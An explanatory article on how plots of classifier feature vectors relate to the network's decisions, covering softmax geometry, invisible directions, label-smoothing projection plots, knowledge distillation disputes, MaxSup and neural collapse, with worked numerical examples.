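# Plotting samples against class directions and centroids to explain classifier decisions

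## How a classifier turns features into a decision, and what a plot of features keeps

A neural classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from a large collection of labeled examples instead of following handwritten rules. Training adjusts its weights, the many numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels. An accurate classifier can still be hard to explain, because it outputs only a label and a percentage, without a reason.

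One common way to look for the reason behind a classifier's decision is to plot its features, the few hundred or few thousand numbers to which the network has reduced the input before its last step. Researchers treat each sample's features as a point in space and plot many samples together, along with markers that represent the classes. A photograph labelled "dog" looks reliably classified if its point lies deep among the other dogs, and doubtful if it lies halfway to the wolves. Some researchers instead compute a score from the same geometry, such as the distance from a sample to the average of its class. How far these plots and scores explain a decision depends on the network's last step, where the arithmetic is simple enough to work through in full.

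### From an input to a probability

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is that input's feature vector at that layer. Here, "feature vector" means the one from the penultimate layer, just before the class scores, unless otherwise specified. All the feature vectors a network produces at one layer make up its representation at that layer. Feature vectors are long, with 2,048 numbers in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 768 in the newer Swin-T, according to Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*.

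The final layer, often called the head, turns this vector into one score per class, called a logit. For each class, the head has a class weight vector, with one weight per feature, and a single number called the bias. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product) and adds the bias. With h for the feature vector, w_c for the weight vector of class c and b_c for its bias, the logit is w_c·h + b_c.

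Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The outputs are positive and sum to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the largest output. Softmax doesn't guarantee that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. This property is called calibration, and it has to be measured.

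Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, since the common factor cancels in the division. Only differences between logits matter, and for any two classes c and j they give an exact identity:

log(p_c / p_j) = (w_c − w_j)·h + (b_c − b_j)

The left side is the log-odds of c against j. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, derives the equation for a head without biases and points out that the differences between weight vectors matter as well as the vectors themselves, since each difference defines the boundary between two classes. To explain why a network classified a sample as "dog" rather than "wolf", the relevant axis for a plot is therefore the dog weights minus the wolf weights. Moving a sample along the dog weight vector can lower its log-odds of dog against wolf if the move raises the wolf logit more than the dog logit.

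For example, a classifier with three features and no biases might have three classes with weight vectors A = (2, 0, 1), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (−2, −2, 1). For the sample (1, 0.5, 0), the logit of A is 2×1 + 0×0.5 + 1×0 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for B and −3 for C.

| Feature vector | Logits (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 4, 2, −6 | 0.88, 0.12, below 0.001 |
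| (0.5, 0.25, 0) | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 |
| (1, 0.5, 10) | 12, 11, 7 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |

### Length and angle

A dot product is also the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each logit therefore depends on the length of the weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the angle between them. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) state in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* that the angle determines the predicted class, while the feature vector's length affects only the confidence.

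The second and third rows of the table show this. Doubling the sample doubles every logit, so the order stays A, B, C while the top probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Halving it lowers the top probability to 0.59. A longer sample gives more probability to whichever class its direction favours, so, as Beggas notes, a misclassified sample that moves outward becomes more confidently misclassified.

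Without biases, each class occupies a cone with its tip at the origin, the point where all features are zero. Real heads usually have biases, so Park and colleagues tested how closely their class regions match this description. They took correctly classified feature vectors from four image classifiers and moved each one to the origin in 100 equal steps, noting when the label first changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the label changed on average at step 99.8 or later for three of the networks and at step 99.7 for the fourth. The earliest average change was at step 90, for the network DeiT-T on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They also found that most biases are very close to zero at the end of training, which would explain why the regions stay nearly cone-shaped.

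The network reliably predicts the class whose weight vector has the smallest angle to the feature vector only if the weight vectors have about the same length, because a longer weight vector gives a larger logit at the same angle. The length of the feature vector is also a poor guide to how confident the network should be. Tian and colleagues argue that once most training samples are classified correctly, the easiest way to reduce the training loss further is to make all feature vectors longer, including those of hard samples. They suspect this partly explains why confidence stays high when the input data change and accuracy falls.

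### Invisible directions

The last row of the table shows a problem with plotting features. The samples (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 10) lie 10 units apart but have identical class probabilities. All three classes give the third feature a weight of 1, so raising it increases every logit by the same amount, which softmax cancels. The third axis is therefore an invisible direction, meaning that a feature vector can move any distance along it without changing any class probability.

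From the first sample to the second, the vector's length rises from 1.1 to 10.1 and its cosine with A falls from 0.80 to 0.53. A plot of either quantity would show a large change, but would not reveal that the classifier's output is the same for both samples.

Nearly every head with few classes has directions in feature space that it ignores. With K classes, subtracting one class's weight vector from each of the others gives K − 1 differences, which fix all the log-odds. The probabilities therefore depend on at most K − 1 directions, and a step at right angles to all of them changes nothing. A network with 10 classes and 512 features has at least 512 − 9 = 503 independent directions that don't affect the probabilities. Outlier detectors can use this. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that flags unusual samples by measuring the part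 of an input that a layer's weights cancel out.

When classes outnumber features, there may be no invisible directions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives the example of ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has enough class weight vectors to span the whole feature space, so its head need not discard any information. Information is lost in the next step if someone keeps only the top probability as a measure of trust. At any given point, a small move along 767 of the 768 directions leaves that probability unchanged to a first approximation, and the one direction that does change it varies from input to input.

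A classifier can nearly ignore some feature directions even when it has more classes than features. A language model is a classifier with one class for each word or word fragment that could come next. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 50,257 classes and 768 features. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found about a dozen directions that its final weights shrink almost to nothing, yet certain units in the last layer write strongly into those directions.

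A normalisation step just before the final weights explains this. It rescales each vector to a standard size, so adding length in a nearly invisible direction shrinks everything else. This pulls the logits together and lowers the confidence, but mostly leaves the chosen word unchanged. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by retraining GPT-2 Medium without the normalisation. Overriding three of these units raised the original model's prediction error but had no effect on the retrained model. Whether a direction is invisible therefore depends on where in the network the vectors are taken. The claim holds for vectors taken after the last nonlinear step, but a plot of earlier vectors needs its own argument.

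### What a flat picture keeps

A plot cannot show 512 dimensions directly, so a projection reduces each feature vector to its coordinates along one, two or three chosen directions. The projection discards everything at right angles to those directions, so the choice of directions determines what the plot can show. Researchers often use class directions, meaning any directions that represent a class or a contrast between classes. A class direction can be a weight vector, a class centroid (the average feature vector of the samples in one class), the difference between two centroids, or an axis fitted to the data.

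The most common way to choose the axes, principal component analysis (PCA), ignores the classes. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a statistical guide, notes that in practice two components often capture over 95% of the variance. That percentage does not measure how much the plot keeps of what the classifier uses to decide. If samples in the three-class example vary independently along each feature, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first two and 10 along the third, the variances are 1, 1 and 100. The first principal component is then the third axis, which carries 98% of the variance, and a plot along it would show only what the classifier ignores. Adding a second component would recover part of what matters here.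 In the network with 503 invisible directions, however, both axes of a PCA plot could be invisible directions, and a reader could not tell this from the plot.

This can happen, but it does not describe typical networks. Training rewards a network for separating its classes, so the visible directions often account for much of the variation. Comparing the plot's axes with the weight differences can distinguish the two situations, which the variance figure cannot do.

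Park and colleagues avoided projection in some of their pictures by inserting an extra layer that reduces the features to two numbers and training the network with that layer in place. The plot then omits nothing, and one can colour every point of the plane by the class the network would assign it. However, it depicts a different network from the one people use. Methods such as t-SNE, which distort the space to keep near neighbours together, have no fixed axes.

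### When the nearest landmark is the wrong answer

People read plots by distance, so a sample beside the marker for class A looks like an A. The head compares dot products instead, which can give a different answer. For example, suppose the sample is h = (1, 0) and two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0), again without biases. The logits are 1 and 3, so the classifier picks the second class. But a reader would pick the first, because the sample is at distance 0 from its marker and 2 from the other.

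The reason shows up when one multiplies out the squared distance:

‖h − w_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_c·h + ‖w_c‖²

The double bars stand for length. The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest weight vector is the one with the largest value of w_c·h − ½‖w_c‖². If all weight vectors have the same length, the last part is also the same for every class, and the nearest weight vector is the one with the largest dot product with h. *A Greedy Approach for Budgeted Maximum Inner Product Search* (2016) states this condition for search systems, which look for the stored vector with the largest dot product with a query. Biases can also make the two agree. If each class has a bias of −½‖w_c‖², plus any constant shared by all classes, the logits rank the classes by distance. In the example those biases are −0.5 and −4.5, the logits become 0.5 and −1.5, and the classifier now picks the first class,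 as a person looking at the plot would.

Search engineers can make the nearest vector the one with the largest dot product without changing the dot-product ranking. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) explains that they append a coordinate to each stored vector, chosen so that all the vectors have equal length, and append a zero to the query. The weight (1, 0) becomes (1, 0, √8), while (3, 0) becomes (3, 0, 0). Their squared distances from the query (1, 0, 0) are then 8 and 4, so the second class is nearest, as the dot product requires. The original two-dimensional plot lacks the added coordinate, so its distances rank the classes differently.

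The plot and the classifier can disagree on more than a few samples near a boundary. Suppose we add a third class with weight vector (−1, 0). The logits for a sample (x, y) are now x, 3x and −x, and the first is never larger than both of the others, so the classifier never prefers the class with weight vector (1, 0). The plot still shows a marker for that class, and some points are closest to it. In general, a head without biases can never choose a class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other weight vectors. Demeter and colleagues showed this in 2020. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) takes up the result and, as its title indicates, real models seldom have such classes.

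Choosing the nearest class centroid is equivalent to using the centroids as weight vectors, with biases of −½ times their squared lengths. Beggas gives a simple case in which this rule matches a head without biases, where every weight vector is the same positive multiple of its class centroid and all the centroids have the same length. Networks tend to approach a similar state late in training, a tendency called neural collapse, but an ordinary network may not have reached it.

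A deeper reason for care with distances, which Beggas also works out, is that stretching the feature space and shrinking the weights to compensate leaves every logit unchanged. In the three-class example, multiplying the first feature of every sample by 10 and dividing the first weight of every class by 10 changes no probabilities, but it places samples that differed mainly in the first feature almost ten times as far apart. Two networks can therefore produce the same outputs for every input and give quite different scatter plots. Because the outputs alone do not determine the distances, interpreting a distance requires further facts about how the network came to have that geometry.

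### Reading a property out, and changing it

Many plots concern properties other than the network's own classes, such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers usually study these with a linear probe, a linear classifier they fit to a network's feature vectors after the network is trained, to test whether they can read the property from those vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study image classifiers, and found that the classes become easier to separate with each deeper layer.

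A successful probe shows that the information is present in the features, but not that the network uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the worked example, if the third feature recorded whether a photograph was taken at night, a probe could detect night perfectly even though the choice among A, B and C would not depend on it. Many probes can also reach the same accuracy while pointing in different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes, so accuracy cannot show which direction, if any, the model relies on.

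Finding out requires an intervention, which means changing a feature vector inside the running model and checking whether the output changes. One can add a multiple of a direction, swap in the values from another input, or remove a direction by setting the vector's component along it to zero. In the example, removing the third axis from any sample changes no probability. Removing the direction A − B = (2, −2, 0) from the sample (1, 0.5, 0) leaves (0.75, 0.75, 0). The classifier gave A a higher probability than B before this removal, and gives them equal probabilities after it.

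Real networks also show a difference between what probes can read from features and what affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models trained to count objects, which keep a separate feature vector for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors for patches that contained objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these patches, but swapping their vectors no longer affected the answer.

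Interventions also need interpretation. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the model does not use the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere, and that a changed output may be a side effect of the edit. Even so, an intervention tests something that a scatter plot cannot. Three questions therefore help in judging any plot of feature vectors. Does it show the directions on which the decision depends? Does it preserve the distances that viewers will read from it, and do those distances agree with the classifier's rule? Has anyone intervened along the plotted direction to see whether the output changes?

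## Label smoothing: samples plotted on the plane through three class weight vectors

A plot whose axes come from the class weight vectors can keep the directions on which a decision depends. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) introduced such a plot to study label smoothing, a training technique that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed for the Inception family of image classifiers. Label smoothing was already common in image classification, translation and speech recognition, but little was known about why it worked. It changes only the targets that the network is trained to match.

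### Hard and smoothed targets

Ordinary training uses hard targets, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing mixes the hard target with an even spread over all the classes:

smoothed target for class k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

Here y_k is the hard target (1 or 0), K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01.

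Softmax never outputs exactly 1, so no finite set of logits matches a hard target. Training can always lower the loss by raising the correct logit further above the rest, and once that gap is large, differences among the wrong logits barely affect the loss. Finite logits can match a smoothed target exactly. In the ten-class case, the correct logit must exceed every wrong logit by log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5, so the wrong logits must all be equal. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) analysed this difference for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. With hard targets and separable classes, the logits grow without limit, while smoothing and similar penalties gather them around a finite value.

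Müller and colleagues restated the condition on logits as one on distances, using the identity that relates a dot product to a squared distance. If all the weight vectors have the same length, equal logits for the wrong classes mean that the sample is equally far from those classes' weight vectors. Smoothing should therefore pull each training sample close to the weight vector of its own class and keep it equally far from all the others.

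### Drawing the plane

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* picks three classes, finds an orthonormal basis of the plane through their weight vectors (two perpendicular vectors of length 1), and projects samples from those classes onto the plane. It treats each bias as an extra weight on a feature that always equals 1.

Suppose a network without biases has four features and four classes, with weight vectors A = (2, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 2, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 2, 0) and D = (0, 0, 0, 2), and we plot A, B and C. We can put the origin of the plot at A. The step from A to B is (−2, 2, 0, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2.83, gives the first axis, (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The step from A to C is (−2, 0, 2, 0). Subtracting its component along the first axis leaves (−1, −1, 2, 0), and dividing that by its length gives the second axis, (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82, 0). To place a sample, we subtract A from it and take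 the dot product with each axis. The three weight vectors land at (0, 0), (2.83, 0) and (1.41, 2.45), the corners of an equilateral triangle.

| Sample | Feature vector | Place in the plot | Logits (A, B, C, D) | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.71, −1.22) | 8, 2, 0, 0 | A, 0.997 |
| Q | (4, 0, 1, 0) | (−1.41, 0) | 8, 0, 2, 0 | A, 0.997 |
| R | (1.805, 0, 0, 0) | (0.14, 0.08) | 3.61, 0, 0, 0 | A, 0.925 |
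| S | (1.805, 0, 0, 5) | (0.14, 0.08) | 3.61, 0, 0, 10 | D, 0.998 |

P and Q both come close to the hard target for class A and have the same loss, but they land 1.4 units apart because P leans towards B and Q towards C. A class whose samples vary like this forms a broad cluster. R meets the smoothed target for α = 0.1 exactly and lands just inside the A corner. The plane contains the differences between the three weight vectors, so each position in it corresponds to exactly one set of log-odds among A, B and C. Any other sample that meets the smoothed target therefore lands on the same spot as R, and the plot is exact for the choice among these three classes. It doesn't show the fourth class, D, so S lies on top of R although the network assigns S to D.

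### Triangles and an arc

Müller and colleagues plotted training images and validation images, which the network had not trained on, separately. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10, they plotted 100 samples each of airplanes, automobiles and birds. Training with hard targets produced distinct but broad clusters. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and formed a regular triangle.

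A ResNet-56 network showed the same contrast for beavers, dolphins and otters from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The coordinates were also much larger under hard targets, as one would expect if training keeps widening the gaps between logits. The pattern appeared again in Inception-v4 on ImageNet, with tench (a freshwater fish), meerkats and cleavers.

They also plotted two classes that are easily confused, toy poodles and miniature poodles, with tench as the third. Under hard targets the two poodle clusters lay close together and graded continuously into the tench, so one could in principle have measured how tench-like a particular poodle was. Under smoothing that gradation almost disappeared, and the poodles lay along an arc. The network had trouble separating the two breeds even on its training images, so the samples spread out between them, but smoothing kept each one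 at about the same distance from the tench weight vector, which produced the arc.

### Testing whether smoothing erases resemblances

The plots suggested that smoothing erases information about how much a sample resembles the other classes. Knowledge distillation can test this because it is supposed to pass on that information. A small network, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax enlarges the small probabilities of wrong classes, which gives the student more to learn from.

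Müller and colleagues first noticed a problem while trying to reproduce an older distillation result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. When they used label smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher improved to 0.59%, but its student got worse, at 0.91%. Because this comparison both removed dropout and added smoothing, it doesn't by itself show that smoothing harmed the student.

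Their experiment on CIFAR-10 was cleaner. It trained AlexNet students only on the outputs of ResNet-56 teachers, without the true labels, and compared them with AlexNets trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy for α up to 0.6. All the students of teachers trained on hard targets beat the AlexNets that had no teacher, whereas students of the more accurate, smoothed teachers did no better than those AlexNets and sometimes did worse.

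This test assumes that distillation does more than soften the targets, and later work supports this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that smoothing and distillation bring similar gains on the full CIFAR training sets but behave quite differently on smaller ones, and therefore rejected the idea that distillation is just a form of smoothing.

Müller and colleagues also tried to measure the loss of information directly. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the training set, made randomly cropped and flipped copies, and estimated the mutual information between the image and the difference of its airplane and dog logits, which is how much can be learned from the difference about which image produced it. This is at most log 600 (about 6.4), when the difference identifies every image, and log 2 (about 0.7) when it identifies only the class. The estimate rose quickly at the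 start of training and then fell slowly, especially with smoothing, and late in training it stayed slightly above log 2. This supports the idea that the clusters collapse. However, the estimate is rough because it uses five copies per image and assumes that the logit differences follow a bell curve. It also covers only the contrast between airplanes and dogs, while a student could learn from a dog's resemblance to all the other classes.

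*Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared model outputs with experts' grades of how closely pages of old handwriting matched several types of script. Smoothing reduced the model's overconfidence but did not bring its outputs closer to the experts' grades. On a measure where lower is closer, the smoothed model scored 0.300 for whole pages and the hard-target model 0.290, a difference within the margin of error. A model trained on the experts' grades scored 0.256. Smoothing would not be expected to bring the outputs closer, because it gives every wrong class the same target and so adds no information about which classes are similar.

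### Tight clusters with sensible confidence

Smoothing also reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Müller and colleagues measured a drop from 0.150 to 0.024 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.071 to 0.035 for Inception-v4 on ImageNet. Training with hard targets and then adjusting the temperature gave a similar error on CIFAR-100 (0.021) and a lower one on ImageNet (0.022).

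They called these results "somewhat surprising" given the plots. The network's confidence varied across new images, even though the training samples of a class sat at nearly one point and so received nearly the same confidence. On CIFAR-100, a cluster that was very tight in training spread towards the centre of the triangle on validation images, covering the full range of confidence. Beck and colleagues found the same loosening on test data in their much simpler linear model, and attribute it to a mismatch between the noise in a finite training set and the true signal. Judging the label of a new sample therefore requires the plot of held-out images, because the training plot makes the network's confidence look far more uniform than it is in use.

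### Lengths, choice of classes and accuracy

The argument about distances assumes that the weight vectors have equal lengths. Müller and colleagues say only that the squared length "is usually constant across classes", and give no measurements. Constant gaps between logits are enough to produce tight clusters whatever the lengths, since those gaps fix a sample's place in the plane. But a sample with equal logits for the wrong classes is equally far from them only if their weight vectors have the same length. If B's had length 2 and C's had length 3, the squared distances would differ by 5.

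*COLAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) draws the same kind of plot for the CIFAR-100 classes man, palm tree and pine tree, with the weight vectors marked as stars. It also reports the distances between the weight vectors after scaling each to length 1, so these distances depend only on the angles between the vectors, not on their original lengths. With hard targets, the two trees were 1.26 apart and each was about 1.43 from man. With label smoothing, the trees were 1.37 apart, and man was 1.46 from palm tree and 1.40 from pine tree. The triangle was therefore closer to equilateral, and the weight vectors of the two trees were no longer much more similar to each other than to that of man.

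A model's class weight vectors cannot always all be equally distant from one another. Müller and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a translation model with 512 features and about 30,000 word pieces as classes.

The plots also depend on which classes are chosen. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form about 166 million sets of three, and the 2019 paper shows two of them. Each plot leaves out 997 classes, any of which could be the real rival for a given sample, as D was for S in the example. Measuring all the classes at once avoids this problem. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) compared the centres of all the clusters in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and found that smoothing spaces them evenly. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that smoothed networks reach neural collapse, the symmetric arrangement of tight class clusters, faster and more fully. The triangles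 are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the classes chosen, but a single plane may still not fully explain why a sample got its label.

Label smoothing tightens the clusters without making the classifier much more accurate. AlexNet scored 86.8% with hard targets and 86.7% with smoothing, Inception-v4 scored 80.9% both ways, and ResNet-56 rose from 72.1% to 72.7%. Accuracy depends on which side of a decision boundary each sample falls, and a cluster can shrink a lot without any sample crossing one. When a training sample sits deep inside a tight cluster, much of the reason is the training targets, so we can infer little about the sample from its position.

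### A dispute about teachers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) redrew the plot with ResNet-50 in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* and came to the opposite conclusion about teachers. They agreed that smoothing tightens the clusters, but found that it also moved the clusters for the two poodle breeds apart. They argued that a student gains much more from this clearer separation between the breeds than from knowing how much a poodle resembles a tench, since those are easy to tell apart.

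To support this, they measured the variance of the output probabilities within each class. Smoothing lowered it from 0.3217 to 0.3106 for ResNet-50 but barely changed it for the smaller ResNet-18 (0.3359 to 0.3358). Students also did slightly better on ImageNet when their ResNet-50 teacher was trained with smoothing instead of hard targets. ResNet-18 students scored 71.8% instead of 71.4%, and ResNet-50 students scored 77.1% instead of 76.3%. They also averaged the outputs over all the samples of each class and found that smoothing preserved the relations between classes. This contradicts the 2019 paper less directly than it seems to, because an average over all poodles cannot show whether individual poodles still differ in their resemblance to other classes.

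Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, proposed that both sides were right, at different temperatures. They trained students of a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet:

| Student | Temperature | Accuracy with hard-target teacher | Accuracy with smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
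| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 67.7% instead of 66.6%, which does not change the order.) They attribute the drop to the effect of a high temperature on the teacher's outputs. For standard poodles, the smoothed teacher's average probability for miniature poodle was at least 100 times as large as for 976 of the other classes. Raising the temperature brings the miniature poodle probability closer to that of the correct class and leaves most of the others negligible, so the student learns to place the two breeds close together, which undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues had seen.

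Chandrasegaran and colleagues checked this without relying on a plot by measuring distances between class centroids in the students' features. They compared each of ten dog and snake classes with 4 similar and 20 dissimilar classes. On training images, when the temperature rose from 1 to 3, each class moved relatively closer to the similar classes and away from the dissimilar ones in both students. On validation images, one snake class in the ResNet-50 student did the opposite.

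This reconciliation does not explain every result. It fits the MNIST result, where the student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. But in the 2019 CIFAR-10 experiment, distillation from the smoothed teachers used temperature 1, where smoothing should have been harmless, and the students still did no better than those trained without a teacher. In the table, the ResNet-50 student did better with the smoothed teacher even at temperature 3. Temperature matters, but so do the student and the dataset, and the plot of the teacher's features does not show which effect will be larger.

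The 2022 plots also differ slightly from the original ones. The published code projects samples onto the three-dimensional space spanned by the three weight vectors, then uses PCA to choose two axes. In the four-class example, that space includes the direction (1, 1, 1, 0), which does not affect the choice among A, B and C, but PCA could still select it as an axis.

### From erased resemblances to MaxSup

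If smoothing discards information, the features should also be less useful for tasks the network did not train on. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each of several losses, froze them, and fitted linear classifiers to their features for other image datasets. Smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy on seven of the eight other datasets. The largest drop was on car models, from 60.3% to 54.8%. Retraining the whole network on each new task removed the difference.

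*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this to how smoothing treats mistakes. It shows that smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to α times the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the average logit. On a correctly classified sample, this penalty limits overconfidence. On a misclassified one, it still pushes the correct logit down, which widens the gap to the top-scoring wrong class. MaxSup instead penalises the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to. With DeiT-Small, a transformer image classifier, accuracy on ImageNet was 75.91% with smoothing, 75.98% with smoothing without the part that widens this gap, and 76.12% with MaxSup. The first two figures differ by less than the usual variation between training runs of this network, so that part seems to reduce accuracy very little.

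Zhou and colleagues plotted 80 images per class using the 2019 projection. They chose some classes for their similarity and others because one of the trained models often confused them, so the plots are useful illustrations but not a fair sample of ImageNet. In the plots, MaxSup gave better separated classes with more variation inside each. The plots come from DeiT-Small, but the feature measurements come from ResNet-50. These measurements are the average distance within a class, a separation score from Kornblith and colleagues (1 minus the within-class distance divided by the overall distance), and the accuracy of a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on the frozen features. Zhou and colleagues also tested the logit penalty, which shrinks all the logits together.

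| Training method | Distance within classes | Separation score | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |
| Logit penalty | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |

The distances and separation scores, measured on validation images, show that smoothing compresses classes and that MaxSup compresses them less. They don't establish that compression makes features transfer badly. The logit penalty leaves more variation within classes than MaxSup does, yet its features transfer worst of all. The separation score doesn't establish the cause of poor transfer either, since MaxSup separates the classes more than smoothing does and still transfers better.

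The size of the transfer gap also depends on how carefully one fits the linear classifier. When Zhou and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for it, the CIFAR-10 accuracies rose to 91.7% for hard targets, 90.1% for smoothing and 91.0% for MaxSup. This reduced MaxSup's advantage over smoothing from 6.4 points to 0.9. In that comparison, MaxSup was still ahead of smoothing on all six collections and behind hard targets on five.

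## Neural collapse: when the nearest class centroid gives the classifier's answer

Many feature plots mark each class with its centroid instead of its weight vector. The classifier doesn't compute distances to centroids, so such a plot can explain its decisions only if the nearest centroid usually belongs to the class with the largest logit. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that image classifiers approach this state when trained long enough, a process they named neural collapse.

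### Four changes late in training

Let μ_c be the centroid of class c over the training samples, μ_G the average of all training samples, and m_c = μ_c − μ_G the centred centroid. With K classes, the four findings are:

| Change as training continues | Formula |
|---|---|
| The training samples of each class gather at its centroid | h − μ_c → 0 |
| The centred centroids become equally long and equally angled | ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_j‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_j) → −1/(K − 1) |
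| The weight vectors line up with the centred centroids | w_c/‖W‖ − m_c/‖M‖ → 0 |
| The classifier picks the class with the nearest centroid | class with largest w_c·h + b_c → class with smallest ‖h − μ_c‖ |

Here ‖W‖ is the overall size of the weight vectors together, and ‖M‖ is the overall size of the centred centroids. Dividing by them removes any difference in scale.

The value −1/(K − 1) follows from symmetry. If all classes have the same number of samples, the centred centroids add up to zero. When they are scaled to length 1 and the cosine between any two of them is g, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)g. This must equal zero, so g = −1/(K − 1), and K equally angled vectors cannot be spread further apart. For 3 classes the cosine is −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees. For 10 classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and for 1,000 it is barely more than 90.

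In a fully collapsed network, any three class centroids form an equilateral triangle. Every other centroid is equally far from the three corners, so when the centroids are projected onto the triangle's plane, all the others land at its centre.

### Why the two rules coincide

Papyan and colleagues proved that collapsed samples and symmetric centroids imply the other two changes if the final layer is the best linear classifier for those features. The proof covers squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For squared error, the weights are w_c = αm_c, with the same positive α for every class, and the biases are a constant minus αm_c·μ_G. The logit of class c is therefore αm_c·(h − μ_G) plus that constant. The squared distance from h to the centroid of class c is −2m_c·(h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖² plus a term that is the same for every class. If the centred centroids are equally long,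 the class with the largest logit also has the nearest centroid. This holds for any feature vector h, including one far from every cluster.

For example, suppose the overall mean is at the origin, the biases are zero, and each weight vector is twice its class centroid. The centroids are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The sample (0.3, 0.4) has logits of 0.60, 0.39 and −0.99, and squared distances to the centroids of 0.65, 0.86 and 2.24, so the largest logit and the nearest centroid both give A. If we double the lengths of centroid A and its weight vector, A's logit rises to 1.2 and its squared distance from the sample rises to 3.05. The classifier still picks A, but the nearest centroid is now B.

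### What the 2020 study measured

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifier, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They removed samples where necessary so that every class in a dataset had the same number of samples. For each architecture, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, which made 480 networks in all. They kept the network with the lowest final test error for each combination of dataset and architecture.

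They followed each change with its own measure:

- For the spread within classes, they compared the within-class covariance with the covariance of the centroids, so that a mere change of scale would not count as collapse.
- For lengths, they used the standard deviation divided by the average, and for angles the average gap between the cosines and −1/(K − 1).
- For alignment, they rescaled the matrices of weights and centred centroids to the same size and took the squared distance between them.
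- For the decision rule, they counted the test images on which the classifier and the nearest training centroid gave different classes.

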